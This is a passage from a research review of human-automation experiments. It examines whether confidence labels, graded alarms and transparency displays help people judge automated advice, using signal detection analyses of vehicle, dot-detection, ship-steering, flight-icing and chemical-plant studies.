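With the fuller display, students' correct decisions took 2.0 seconds longer at low confidence than at high confidence, compared with 1.4 seconds longer with the brief display. (One table in the paper appears to swap two of the times, but the averages and effect sizes show the right order.) The extra time did not help students tell right advice from wrong, as d′ with the fuller display was 1.99 at low confidence and 2.01 at high confidence.

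Later experiments with vehicle missions tested other ways to encourage checking. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people whose trust was inappropriate were told to take their time and check the display carefully, but this did not improve accuracy.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let students decide on each mission whether to see the fuller display. Across two experiments with 161 students in total, they chose it on 41% of missions. In the first experiment, students rated each mission's difficulty before choosing, and they tended to choose the fuller display when they expected a harder mission (an average rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the other missions). But they were no more accurate than when the experimenters chose the display for them. The experiments could not isolate the effect of the extra information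 on the missions where students requested it, because those missions were probably harder to begin with.

A recommendation may discourage checking. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students choose vehicles both with and without recommendations. Recommendations made their choices faster and more accurate. But when students were given extra display information, they were worse at judging whether it was accurate if they also had a recommendation. A confidence label comes with an answer that the person can accept without checking, which may be why a low-confidence label does so little to improve checking.

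A similar pattern appears in a perception task without advice. In *Prior Information Shapes Perceptual Confidence*, an experiment from 2025, people saw a cue before each trial that indicated a high, low or random probability for what they were about to see. Their criterion was −0.03 after the high-probability cue, 0.42 after the random one and 0.70 after the low-probability one. The cues changed which answer people leaned towards, but sensitivity, their ability to tell the two states apart, did not differ reliably.

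### How large a benefit the experiment could exclude

Pooled d′ was 0.01 lower with labels than without, and the 95% interval for this difference runs from roughly −0.31 to +0.29. The ideal user's gain of about 0.17 and a loss of the same size are both well inside that range. The data therefore support a weaker claim than the full title of the 2024 paper, which states that confidence information does not improve the accuracy of automation use.

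A gain of 0.29, the top of the interval, would mean about five more correct decisions in 200. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from such labels, but weak evidence against a small one.

The students could not have been expected to gain the full 0.17, because they moved their criterion much less than an ideal user would. Someone with a d′ of 1.85 at both levels who used the students' two criteria would have a pooled d′ of about 1.95, a gain of 0.10. An experiment comparing separate groups would need roughly 1,200 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

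Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the labels had little overall effect because high- and low-confidence missions were equally common, so their effects roughly cancelled out. This could explain why the two groups had similar averages for acceptance, decision time and workload, but not why they had similar d′. If people set more suitable criteria for the two kinds of advice, pooled d′ should rise even when both labels are equally common. A simpler explanation is that the students' shift was too small to produce a detectable gain.

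The experiment could have measured the effect of the labels more precisely if each student had worked both with and without them. Every student used both the brief and the fuller display, but only half saw confidence labels, so the comparison between displays had less than half the statistical error of the comparison between label groups. If the effect of the labels had varied between students about as much as the effect of the display, having every student work under both label conditions would have given the experiment about a two-in-three chance of detecting a gain of 0.17.

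### What the fuller display added

The fuller display did improve accuracy. The table combines students with and without labels.

| | Brief display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Workload | 4.5 | 4.2 |

(The paper's summary table appears to transpose the two hit rates. Its detailed results and statistical tests show that the higher rate belongs to the fuller display.)

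At these rates, decisions were correct in about 86.5% of missions, up from about 82.5%. The 95% interval for the gain in d′ is roughly 0.20 to 0.48. Students also trusted the aid more and found it more usable.

The display helped students tell right advice from wrong, but they did not catch more errors because it also made them more inclined to accept advice. If their criterion had stayed at −0.25, the higher d′ would have raised correct rejections by about 5 percentage points. The shift towards acceptance cancelled most of this gain and added to the gain in hits.

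Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers that transparency may lead people to rely too much on incorrect advice. That concern is reasonable where such errors do serious harm. But if accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally bad, the ideal criterion for an aid that is right 75% of the time and a user with a d′ of 2.15 is −0.51. The students' criterion was −0.39, which means they still accepted too little advice.

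The confidence labels did not make the display more useful. With the fuller display, d′ rose by 0.30 among students who saw labels and by 0.39 among those who didn't. The interval for the difference between these gains runs from about −0.37 to +0.19, so the labels could still have added a modest amount. The fuller display raised d′ by 0.23 for "somewhat confident" advice and by 0.41 for "highly confident" advice. This difference was not statistically reliable, but it was in the opposite direction to the prediction that people would use the display most effectively when confidence was low.

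An earlier experiment varied the aid's overall reliability instead of its stated confidence. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people an aid that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions, with a medium or high level of transparency. To score a hit, participants had to accept the right plan and correctly judge whether the aid's information was accurate. With medium transparency, participants scored fewer hits with the less reliable aid. High transparency removed this difference.

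Even with high transparency, participants rejected only 65% of the wrong advice from the 90% reliable aid, compared with 76% from the 65% reliable aid. This resembles the drop in correct rejections after "highly confident" advice, but the evidence is weaker. The effect of reliability on correct rejections did not differ significantly between the two levels of transparency (p = 0.12).

The benefit of transparency is also less consistent than the 2024 experiment alone suggests. In the self-selection study, Tatasciore and colleagues found that a fixed fuller display raised hits in both experiments but did not reliably raise d′ in either. When they combined six of their group's experiments, the fuller display raised both hits and d′ but still had no reliable effect on correct rejections.

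### A test with percentages

A ship-steering experiment provides a second direct comparison of advice with and without a confidence cue. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked 56 psychology students to avoid collisions with another ship in an online simulation. An aid recommended turning left or right in 32 of the scenarios, and 24 of these recommendations were correct. Half of the students also saw the aid's confidence as a percentage.

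Unlike in the vehicle experiment, the aid's confidence depended on how hard the case was. It was lower when turning left or right would leave the ships about equally far apart, which made the safer turn harder to identify.

| Displayed confidence | Recommended turns | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 75–80% | 9 | 100% |
| 70–74% | 11 | 73% |
| 65–69% | 12 | 59% |

The percentages brought no measurable benefit. Students who saw them accepted 76.2% of the right advice and 60.6% of the wrong advice, compared with 74.5% and 51.3% for students who did not. If anything, students who saw the percentages caught fewer errors. But there were only eight errors to catch, and the 95% interval for the difference in accepting wrong advice runs from about 8 points lower with the percentages to 26 points higher.

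Pharmer and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results are if the cue has an effect and if it has none. The Bayes factor for wrong advice was 0.45, so the results were about twice as likely if the cue had no effect as if it had one. For right advice it was 0.31, or about three times as likely. Neither is strong evidence that the cue has no effect.

The design also limited how much the displayed confidence could help. The displayed percentages covered a range of only 15 points, while the share of right advice varied by 41 points. A student who took the percentages literally would have underestimated how much the quality of the advice varied. The students were also poor at telling right advice from wrong. The group averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 with percentages and 0.6 without. People with so little evidence of their own should accept nearly all advice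 that is more likely right than wrong, and the advice in every confidence band met that condition.

Together, the two groups accepted 81% of the recommendations on easy problems, 73% on moderate ones and 64% on hard ones. Half of these students saw no percentages, so some of them were probably responding to the difficulty of the problem or to the aid's mistakes on earlier hard problems. Pharmer and colleagues favour the second explanation, that students learned from feedback that the aid did worse on harder problems. Either way, the percentages partly repeated what students already had reason to believe.

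### Possible reasons for the weak effect

Tatasciore and colleagues offer several reasons why other researchers found clearer benefits. One is that low-confidence advice was usually wrong in McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots, whereas "somewhat confident" advice was usually right in the vehicle task. The signal detection calculations showed that this difference alone can make labels far more useful.

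They also point out that people in some successful studies of graded alarms had a second task to do without help. With less time to check advice, people may depend more on the cue, and a fuller display may be more useful if it speeds up checking. Students in the vehicle experiment had only one task. Their correct decisions took, on average, less than half of the 25 seconds available, so they had time to examine the missions themselves whatever the label.

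Using words instead of percentages may also have affected the results, despite the training, but the experiment did not compare the two. The researchers suggest comparing them, and studying how people learn how reliable each label is and how they respond when "somewhat confident" advice is rare.

The participants were students with about two hours of experience, whereas real vehicle operators handle more complex information and several tasks at once. Experts might check low-confidence advice more effectively because they know which mistakes to look for. But they might also have stronger evidence of their own and so gain less from a confidence label.

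Tatasciore and colleagues are most concerned about cases where the aid's confidence is mistaken, for example because it lacks relevant information. Students who saw the labels missed 36% of the errors marked "highly confident", while students without labels missed 27% of all errors. In the experiment, the aid was wrong on one in ten of its highly confident recommendations. If an overconfident aid were wrong on three in ten and people still missed 36% of those errors, they would accept about 11 wrong recommendations per 100 marked "highly confident", instead of about 4.

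## Laboratory detection tasks with graded and plain advice

The dot experiments by Bartlett and McCarley compare graded advice with plain advice from the same aid. Some participants saw the aid's verdict, "orange" or "blue", with a numerical rating of its strength, while others saw only the verdict. The aid helped both groups by about the same amount. People using it were right on about 90% of trials, less than the 93% they would have achieved by copying it.

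Hits and d′ here concern telling orange images from blue ones, not right advice from wrong.

### Three experiments with one aid

Participants played geologists sorting samples of a fictional mineral. Each sample was an image of 256 by 256 pixels. In a mostly orange image, each pixel had a 52% chance of being orange, and in a mostly blue image a 48% chance. After practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid. On aided trials, the aid's message appeared for one second before the image. The image stayed visible until the person answered, and feedback then showed whether the answer was correct.

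The first experiment used verdicts with ratings, and the second used verdicts alone. In the third, which repeated the first, people gained 5 points for each correct answer and lost 5 for each error. Each analysis covered 36 people.

| Advice | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the aid | Gain in d′ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and rating | 84% | 90% | 0.48 (0.20 to 0.75) |
| Verdict only | 85% | 91% | 0.55 (0.35 to 0.76) |
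| Verdict and rating, with points | 84% | 90% | 0.58 (0.33 to 0.83) |

People were about three percentage points less accurate than the aid, so they must have rejected about three more correct verdicts than wrong ones per 100 trials.

### Benchmarks for combining two judgments

Bartlett and McCarley took each person's d′ without the aid and calculated what that person could achieve with it under seven strategies.

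The best strategy, optimal weighting, uses the aid's rating as a second piece of evidence. Suppose that the person's evidence and the aid's evidence each have a spread of 1, and that orange and blue images lie d′ apart on each scale. If the person adds the two with weights w₁ and w₂, the images lie w₁d′person + w₂d′aid apart on the combined scale. The person and the aid make independent errors, so the combined spread is √(w₁² + w₂²). The distance is largest relative to the spread when each weight is proportional to the matching d′, which gives:

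d′ = √(d′person² + d′aid²)

Uniform weighting gives both pieces of evidence the same weight, so the combined d′ is (d′person + d′aid)/√2. For a person with a d′ of 2.3 and an aid with a d′ of 3, the two formulas give 3.78 and 3.75. People therefore don't need to know exactly how good they are compared with the aid.

Without the rating, the best strategy is the contingent cutoff with ideal criteria. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* quotes an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar for the d′ it can reach:

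d′ ≈ √(d′person² + d′aid² − 0.3 × d′person × d′aid)

The term after the minus sign is roughly the loss from reducing the aid's evidence to a verdict. The approximation assumes the designer has chosen the best cutoff for the aid itself.

Two cruder strategies apply only when the person and the aid disagree. Under the coin flip strategy, the person picks one of the two answers at random. Under probability matching, the person sides with the aid as often as the aid is right, here 93% of the time. The hit rates are then:

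coin flip: ½ × (aid's hit rate + person's hit rate)

probability matching: 0.93 × aid's hit rate + 0.07 × person's hit rate

The false alarm rates follow the same formulas. If the person's hit rate is 82% and the aid's is 93%, a coin flip gives 87.5% and probability matching about 92%.

The table combines the three experiments. Its last column shows how far each strategy's d′ is above the d′ people achieved. The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from these published differences. Calculated the same way, people's average d′ without the aid was about 2.3.

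| Strategy | Rule | d′ | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Combine both pieces of evidence with the best weights | 3.8 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| Uniform weighting | Combine them with equal weights | 3.7 | 0.92 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Ideal contingent cutoff | Set the best criterion after each verdict | 3.5 | 0.69 (0.57 to 0.80) |
| No/no | Answer "blue" only if the person and the aid both judge it blue | 3.3 | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.57) |
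| Best decides | Always follow whichever is more accurate | 3.1 | 0.29 (0.17 to 0.41) |
| Probability matching | Side with the aid in 93% of disagreements | 2.9 | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.22) |
| *People with the aid* | | *2.8* | |
| Coin flip | Settle disagreements at random | 2.5 | −0.27 (−0.38 to −0.16) |

People did better than a coin flip and slightly worse than probability matching. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use probability matching to estimate how much an aid will help, but it doesn't describe what people do. Someone who followed probability matching would have criteria about 4.0 apart after "orange" and "blue" verdicts, whereas the participants' criteria were only about 1.3 apart.

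### What the ratings could have added

In the first experiment, people's performance fell short of optimal weighting by 1.06 and of the ideal contingent cutoff by 0.75. The difference, 0.31, is the most that the ratings could have added for someone who already used the verdict perfectly.

The aid raised d′ by 0.07 more in the group without ratings than in the group with them (95% interval −0.27 to 0.41). The ratings could therefore have raised d′ by at most about 0.27, just below the full 0.31. The third experiment shifts the estimate slightly in the ratings' favour, and combining both experiments that used ratings gives an interval for their benefit of roughly −0.30 to +0.26.

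People are unlikely to gain the full 0.31, because the participants gained only about 44% of what an ideal user would have gained from the verdict. If they had used the ratings equally well, the ratings would have added about 0.14, which is well inside the interval. An experiment would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. Like the vehicle experiment, the dot experiments are good evidence against a large benefit but only weak evidence against a modest one.

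Bartlett and McCarley go further and suggest that participants ignored the ratings entirely, perhaps to avoid the effort of reading and remembering them. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because they scored participants separately after "orange" and "blue" verdicts but not after high and low ratings. Participants could have trusted highly rated verdicts a little more without a detectable gain in overall d′.

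The ratings contained usable information. Given how Bartlett and McCarley generated them, verdicts rated above 1 were right 99% of the time, and verdicts rated below 1 were right 80% of the time. The lower group made up 30% of the trials but contained 91% of the errors. A person who is right 84% of the time alone would be right on almost 95% of trials if they copied every verdict rated above 1 and relied on their own judgment for the rest. This rule needs no arithmetic, and its accuracy would have been well above the 90% that participants reached.

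To use the ratings, participants would have needed to discover what cutoff to use. Over 150 aided trials, including practice, a typical participant saw about 45 verdicts rated below 1, of which nine were wrong. Only one of the other 105 was wrong. Participants could in principle have learned this pattern from the feedback, but nobody pointed it out.

### Does a better format help?

One objection is that a message such as "Orange 2.14" meant little to participants. For this aid, 2.14 means odds of about 600 to 1 in favour of orange. Someone who knew this would almost never overrule the aid, but without that knowledge might take "2.14" for moderate support.

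Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, answered this objection with three more experiments on the dot task. In the third, the aid gave its confidence in words. Participants performed similarly with raw values, likelihood ratios, confidence ratings and words, and their performance again matched that of some of the least efficient strategies.

Of these experiments, the one with words comes closest to testing "somewhat" and "highly" confident labels. Bartlett's (2018) thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, covers both sets of experiments. Bartlett reports that the aid improved people's discrimination but that they used it very inefficiently whatever the format. The poor results in 2017 are therefore unlikely to be due mainly to confusing numbers.

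The follow-up is weaker evidence on whether confidence helps at all, because it compared formats with one another and with unaided judgment. The evidence that graded advice is no better than a plain verdict still comes from the 2017 experiments. A clearer format also solves only part of the problem, because someone told that the odds are 39 to 1 still has to judge how strong their own impression of the image is before weighing it against those odds.

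McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people working with an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together. A general inability to combine two opinions is therefore a less likely explanation for the lower efficiency with an aid.

### Small criterion shifts and outright deference

The usual explanation for this inefficiency is a "sluggish" contingent cutoff, meaning that people move their criterion in the right direction after each verdict, but not far enough. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted this model to their 2017 data, the average criterion was −0.54 after an "orange" verdict and 0.60 after a "blue" one, compared with ideal values of −1.19 and 1.19. People shifted a little less than half as far as they should have, compared with about a third in the vehicle experiment.

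People also show this caution in signal detection tasks without an aid, where they adjust their criterion too little when signals become more common or when the payoffs change.

Small shifts seem to explain only part of the loss. A person with a d′ of 2.3 who used the two average criteria on every trial would reach a d′ of about 3.1, but the participants averaged 2.8. Variation between people accounts for some of the difference, because the losses of those who barely shifted were larger than the gains of those who shifted further. People may also vary their strategy from trial to trial.

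Another model, discrete deference, assumes that people form their own judgment and, when the aid's answer differs, switch to that answer on some proportion of trials. This model fitted the 2017 data as well as the contingent cutoff did. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the cutoff because the deference model fitted best only if people's rates of deference were spread evenly from never to always, and they thought it unlikely that people would have no common tendency.

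In the contingent cutoff model, a person overrules the aid when their own evidence is strong, so they call a vivid orange image orange even if the aid's verdict is "blue". In the discrete deference model, the strength of the image does not affect whether the person follows the aid.

*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) compared the models at two levels of difficulty. In two experiments, participants used uncertain numerical readings to decide whether a signal was present. The task was easier for some groups because the average signal and noise readings were further apart. The best-fitting model was a mixture of the two, in which people choose at random on each trial between shifting the criterion and deferring to the aid.

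A "highly confident" label could act on either part of the mixture, by moving the criterion further or by making people defer more often without using their own evidence. More frequent deference would lower sensitivity within the high-confidence level. In the vehicle experiment, d′ was nearly the same at both levels, so there was little sign of extra deference, but the test was crude because there were few errors at the higher level.

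### Better aids and larger losses

If people adjust too little, they should fall furthest short of ideal performance when the ideal adjustment is large. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's discrimination, yet performance was closest to the ideal with the 60% aid and furthest from it with the 96% aid.

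The reason is that people lose little accuracy by ignoring a weak aid or using it poorly, but much more by doing so with a reliable one. A person with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time alone. With ideal criteria, a 60% reliable aid raises that accuracy by half a percentage point, an 85% reliable aid by 6.5 points and a 96% reliable aid by 12.5 points.

The vehicle experiment produced the same pattern between two labels on one aid. Students' criterion was nearly ideal for "somewhat confident" advice but too cautious for "highly confident" advice. The dot experiments suggest that the wording of the labels has little to do with this. People give too little weight to good advice in general, and this hurts their performance most when the advice is labeled high-confidence.

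*Leaving money on the table*, a newer experiment with data collected from 127 people in 2023, varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between groups. Participants fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. In both cases an ideal user would rely more on the aid, but participants did not increase their reliance enough. For example, a person with a d′ of 1 working alone is right only 69% of the time and should overrule a 93% reliable aid only on very strong evidence. Relying more on a good aid would have reduced participants' total mistakes, although they would also have accepted more of its errors.

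### Advice as a restraint or as evidence

Signal detection scores summarise people's answers, and response times can also show how advice affects people while they are deciding. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, used both in an air traffic task where participants decided whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other.

Their model has two running totals of evidence, one for "conflict" and one for "no conflict". The totals grow as the person studies the display, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer. Advice can affect this race in two ways:

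- Excitation speeds up the total for the answer that the aid recommends, so the advice counts directly as evidence.
- Inhibition slows down the total for the opposite answer. The recommended answer then faces weaker competition, but the person still has to find evidence for it.

*Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, an earlier experiment with a 90% reliable aid, found that advice worked mainly by inhibiting the opposite answer. People therefore still needed some information from the display to reach a decision. The 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions, some alone and some with advice. Correct advice made them more accurate, while wrong advice made them slower and less accurate.

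Strickland and colleagues then compared an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. Participants treated the 75% reliable aid mainly as an adviser. With the 95% reliable aid, they also accumulated evidence directly from the advice, so it influenced their answers more independently. The more reliable aid had larger effects on choices and response times, and participants trusted it more. Those who trusted an aid more also tended to take more evidence directly from it. When participants answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matching trials without advice.

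A 2026 tutorial, *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, summarises the pattern across these experiments. People rely mostly on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is more reliable.

The air traffic results may not apply to confidence labels, because those experiments varied the overall reliability of the aid. People had many trials to get used to each level of reliability, whereas a confidence label may change every few seconds, and nobody in these experiments had to switch between ways of using advice that quickly. If the results do apply, "somewhat confident" advice might act as a restraint and "highly confident" advice as direct evidence, which would explain why students in the vehicle experiment decided faster and caught fewer errors at the higher confidence level.

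In this model, inhibition alone can delay an answer that goes against the advice, because the total for that answer takes longer to reach the threshold. A person who takes extra time after a doubtful recommendation may therefore not be examining the display any more thoroughly.

### Graded marks in visual search

Several older experiments found that graded advice helped. Bartlett and McCarley cite one by St. John and Manes (2002), in which an aid marked possible target locations in a search task and ranked them on a five-level scale. People performed better with the graded marks than with plain ones.

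Unlike a rating for a whole image, a mark on a location can help by guiding where a person looks. Suppose an aid marks ten places, one of which contains the target. If the marks are identical, a person who checks them in random order needs 5.5 checks on average to find it. Now suppose two of the marks are strong, and the target is at one of those two 70% of the time. A person who checks the strong marks first needs only three checks on average. If there is time for only three checks, starting with the strong marks raises the chance of finding the target from 30% to about 74%.

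This increases sensitivity because the person gathers better evidence in the same time. A "somewhat confident" label does not direct attention in this way.

Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, notes that the graded marks in St. John and Manes's experiment helped only when they were reliable, and that they made people's search paths more complicated. If the strong marks are often wrong, people start searching in the wrong places.

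Swanson's own experiment used a graded message about the whole image. In it, 115 students decided whether one of five simulated cells had an abnormal shape. One group had no aid. Another had an aid that always gave a verdict, "normal" or "abnormal", and was right 84% of the time. Three other groups had aids that gave a verdict only when the evidence was strong enough and otherwise showed a neutral message.

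| Aid | Trials with a verdict | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 84% |
| Graded, narrow neutral zone | 82% | 90% |
| Graded, medium neutral zone | 64% | 94% |
| Graded, wide neutral zone | 47% | 96% |

All four aids had the same underlying d′ of 2. People detected abnormal cells better with an aid than without one. They did slightly better with the graded aids than with the plain aid, but the difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.15). The width of the neutral zone made no reliable difference either.

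The graded aids provided little benefit over the plain aid because they gave firmer verdicts on some trials but not even a tentative one on the rest. For an ideal user with a d′ of 1.5, the aid with the narrow neutral zone would raise accuracy by about one percentage point over the plain aid, and the aid with the wide zone would lower it by about the same amount. The experiment had 23 people in each group, too few to detect such differences. A designer who wants a cautious aid would do better to show "possibly abnormal" than to show nothing.

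Swanson also describes a simulated baggage-screening experiment by McCarley (2009), in which people were more willing to use a graded aid than a plain one. They preferred graded aids that gave verdicts more often. This greater willingness could be valuable in itself, given how much people lose by ignoring good aids.

### What these tasks leave out

In the dot task, a person can look at the image for longer but has no specific mistake to find, such as a missing rain symbol or a misread fuel figure. If low confidence helps people by prompting them to look for such mistakes, this task would not show that benefit.

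The ratings were also more useful in this task than they would be in many real settings, because a low rating didn't mean the image was harder than usual for the person.

The tasks also differ because the aid was better than its users in the dot task but worse than them in the vehicle task. Evidence that people should trust a superior aid more doesn't apply to an aid they can usually outperform.

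The equal stakes and equal numbers of orange and blue images also simplify the decision. Baggage screeners, for example, look for rare objects among clutter, and a missed weapon is far worse than an unnecessary search. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) found that people used an aid far less efficiently in a realistic search than earlier participants had in abstract detection tasks.

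## Simulators with several tasks at once

Most people who use a decision aid at work are doing something else at the same time. A pilot who gets a warning is also flying the aircraft, and checking the warning takes attention away from flying. Some of the clearest benefits of confidence cues come from simulators that reproduce this conflict, but the results are mixed. Cues improved people's decisions mainly when the lower confidence level marked advice that was usually wrong. People who could skip some checks also had more time for their other task.

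Hits, misses and false alarms in this section concern events, such as a faulty product or a traffic conflict, except in the icing experiment, where hits and correct rejections concern right and wrong advice.

### Choosing what to check

A confidence cue can help people who don't have time to check every recommendation choose which ones to check. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations and labels half of them 90% and half 60%, so 5 of the 90% recommendations and 20 of the 60% recommendations are wrong. Suppose also that a check always reveals any error, and that users accept whatever they don't check. With time for 50 checks and no labels, a user catches 12.5 errors on average, which gives an accuracy of 87.5%. If the user spends all 50 checks on the 60% recommendations, they catch 20 errors and accuracy rises to 95%. An ideal user with a d′ of 2 gained only 1.5 percentage points from the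 same labels by moving the criterion.

This gain disappears if the user can check either everything or nothing. Students in the vehicle experiment had no other task, so they could check nearly everything.

A cue also takes attention to read. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, argues that when people already lack the attention to compare their options, more information of any kind, including a statement of confidence, won't improve their decisions. To help, a cue therefore has to save more attention than it uses.

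### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Research on alarms distinguishes two ways of depending on an aid. Compliance is acting when an alarm sounds. Reliance is trusting the absence of an alarm and continuing with other work.

*Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) explains how an alarm's misses and false alarms affect a second task. If an alarm rarely misses an event, people feel free to concentrate on other work. But they may become complacent and stop looking at the raw data, which makes them unlikely to notice the rare event that the alarm misses. If the alarm misses more events, people keep looking back at the data and the other work suffers. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, so people respond slowly or stop responding (the "cry wolf" effect). Even just checking a false alarm can disrupt the other task, because people then need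 time to find their place in it.

Designers usually set alarms to sound on weak evidence, since a missed event can be disastrous. This makes silence more trustworthy but the alarm less so. A graded alarm can avoid this problem by giving only a "possible" warning on weak evidence, so that its top level can be right nearly every time.

### Pilots and in-flight icing

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. An aid based on a neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw its current confidence and its confidence on the previous few trials.

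Pilots who saw the confidence display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Price, pilots without the display made twice as many errors on the main task. They were also more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when their workload was high.

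Pilots with the display tended to reject all low-confidence advice. This usually paid off, because the aid was right 89% of the time at high confidence and only 25% of the time at low confidence. Price gives its overall reliability as 70%. If all the advice counted as either high- or low-confidence, 100 recommendations would divide roughly like this:

| Aid's confidence | Right advice | Wrong advice |
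|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 8 |
| Low | 7 | 22 |

A pilot who accepted all of this advice would make 30 mistakes. A pilot who accepted only the high-confidence advice would make 15, by accepting 8 wrong recommendations and rejecting 7 right ones. Following this rule alone could therefore halve the errors, which is about the difference Price reports. The match is only rough, because pilots without the display presumably rejected some advice too.

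This habit requires no skill at judging advice. Pooled d′ would be about 1.9, but within-level sensitivity would be zero, since the pilot treats all advice at a given confidence level alike. The pilot would also lose a tenth of the hits, the 7 correct recommendations that the aid gave with low confidence.

The reversals are harder to explain with a fixed habit. A pilot could try one response, watch how the aircraft behaved and then try another, whereas students in the vehicle experiment made one choice per mission. A low-confidence display may have made pilots more willing to abandon a response that wasn't working.

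Pilots also had a lot to gain from ignoring wrong advice about ice. In an earlier experiment with an icing aid, Sarter and a colleague found that inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than they did without the aid. The drop in performance was particularly large when the display showed a command instead of the aircraft's state, and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

It isn't clear how much attention the confidence display took. The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session. All of them missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden. Price objects that a task that everyone fails can't show whether one group was more burdened than the other.

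In Price's own experiment, participants used an aid to choose a prescription drug plan. Those who saw the aid's confidence neither performed better nor trusted the aid more than a control group did. Price concludes that designers should test a confidence display against a control group before investing in one, because its value may depend on the type of decision.

### Graded alarms in a chemical plant

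Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alarms in 1988. The main task in their experiment was tracking, in which a person continually corrects the position of a moving marker. Participants also watched four numbers and decided whether they came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, with help from an alarm that had four levels of likelihood. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that graded alarms can improve how people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. But they tested only four people, so their findings are preliminary.

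Two experiments published in 2014 tested the idea in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals by subtracting one number from another and typing the result within 15 seconds. Meanwhile, an automatic system inspected containers of the finished product and raised an alert if the molecular weight seemed too high. Participants then decided whether to click "repair". They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points for each needless repair or missed fault.

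In one of these experiments, 60 people used either a two-level alarm (green or red) or a three-level alarm (green, yellow or red). Half of each group could open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. The table shows how they responded to alerts.

| | Two-level alarm, red | Three-level alarm, red | Three-level alarm, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that were true | 43% | 88% | 29% |
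| Repaired, when people couldn't check | 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Repaired without checking, when they could | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When people couldn't check the alerts, those with the three-level alarm made fewer wrong decisions. They responded more often to alerts that were probably true and less often to those that were probably false.

When people could check, the two groups made about equally few wrong decisions, but the group with the three-level alarm needed fewer checks. Each alarm raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, and people made an estimated 63 checks with the two-level alarm and 54 with the three-level alarm. The people with the three-level alarm also completed more orders, both when they could check and when they couldn't. This is direct evidence that a graded cue can show people which alerts to check, although the benefit was more time for the second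 task rather than better detection of faults.

### More levels or a better cutoff

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, describes the other 2014 experiment, which added a four-level alarm. The 44 student participants could not check the containers. Before the main block of 100 containers, they practised with the alarm and then learned how often each kind of alert was true.

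| Alarm | Alert | Number of alerts | Share true | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three alarm levels than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer needless repairs. The groups did not differ reliably in the number of missed faults or correct orders.

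The next table shows errors estimated from the number of repairs. The estimates assume that students could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, and that they made no repairs after a green light. The ideal user in the last column loses as few points as possible.

| Alarm | Needless repairs | Missed faults | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions by an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
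| Two-level | 21.8 | 13.8 | 35.6 | 30 |
| Three-level | 10.5 | 12.5 | 23.1 | 18 |
| Four-level | 8.8 | 9.8 | 18.6 | 18 |

By this estimate, the four-level alarm also prevented about four missed faults. With only about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference of that size, so it is weak evidence that graded alarms don't affect the number of missed faults.

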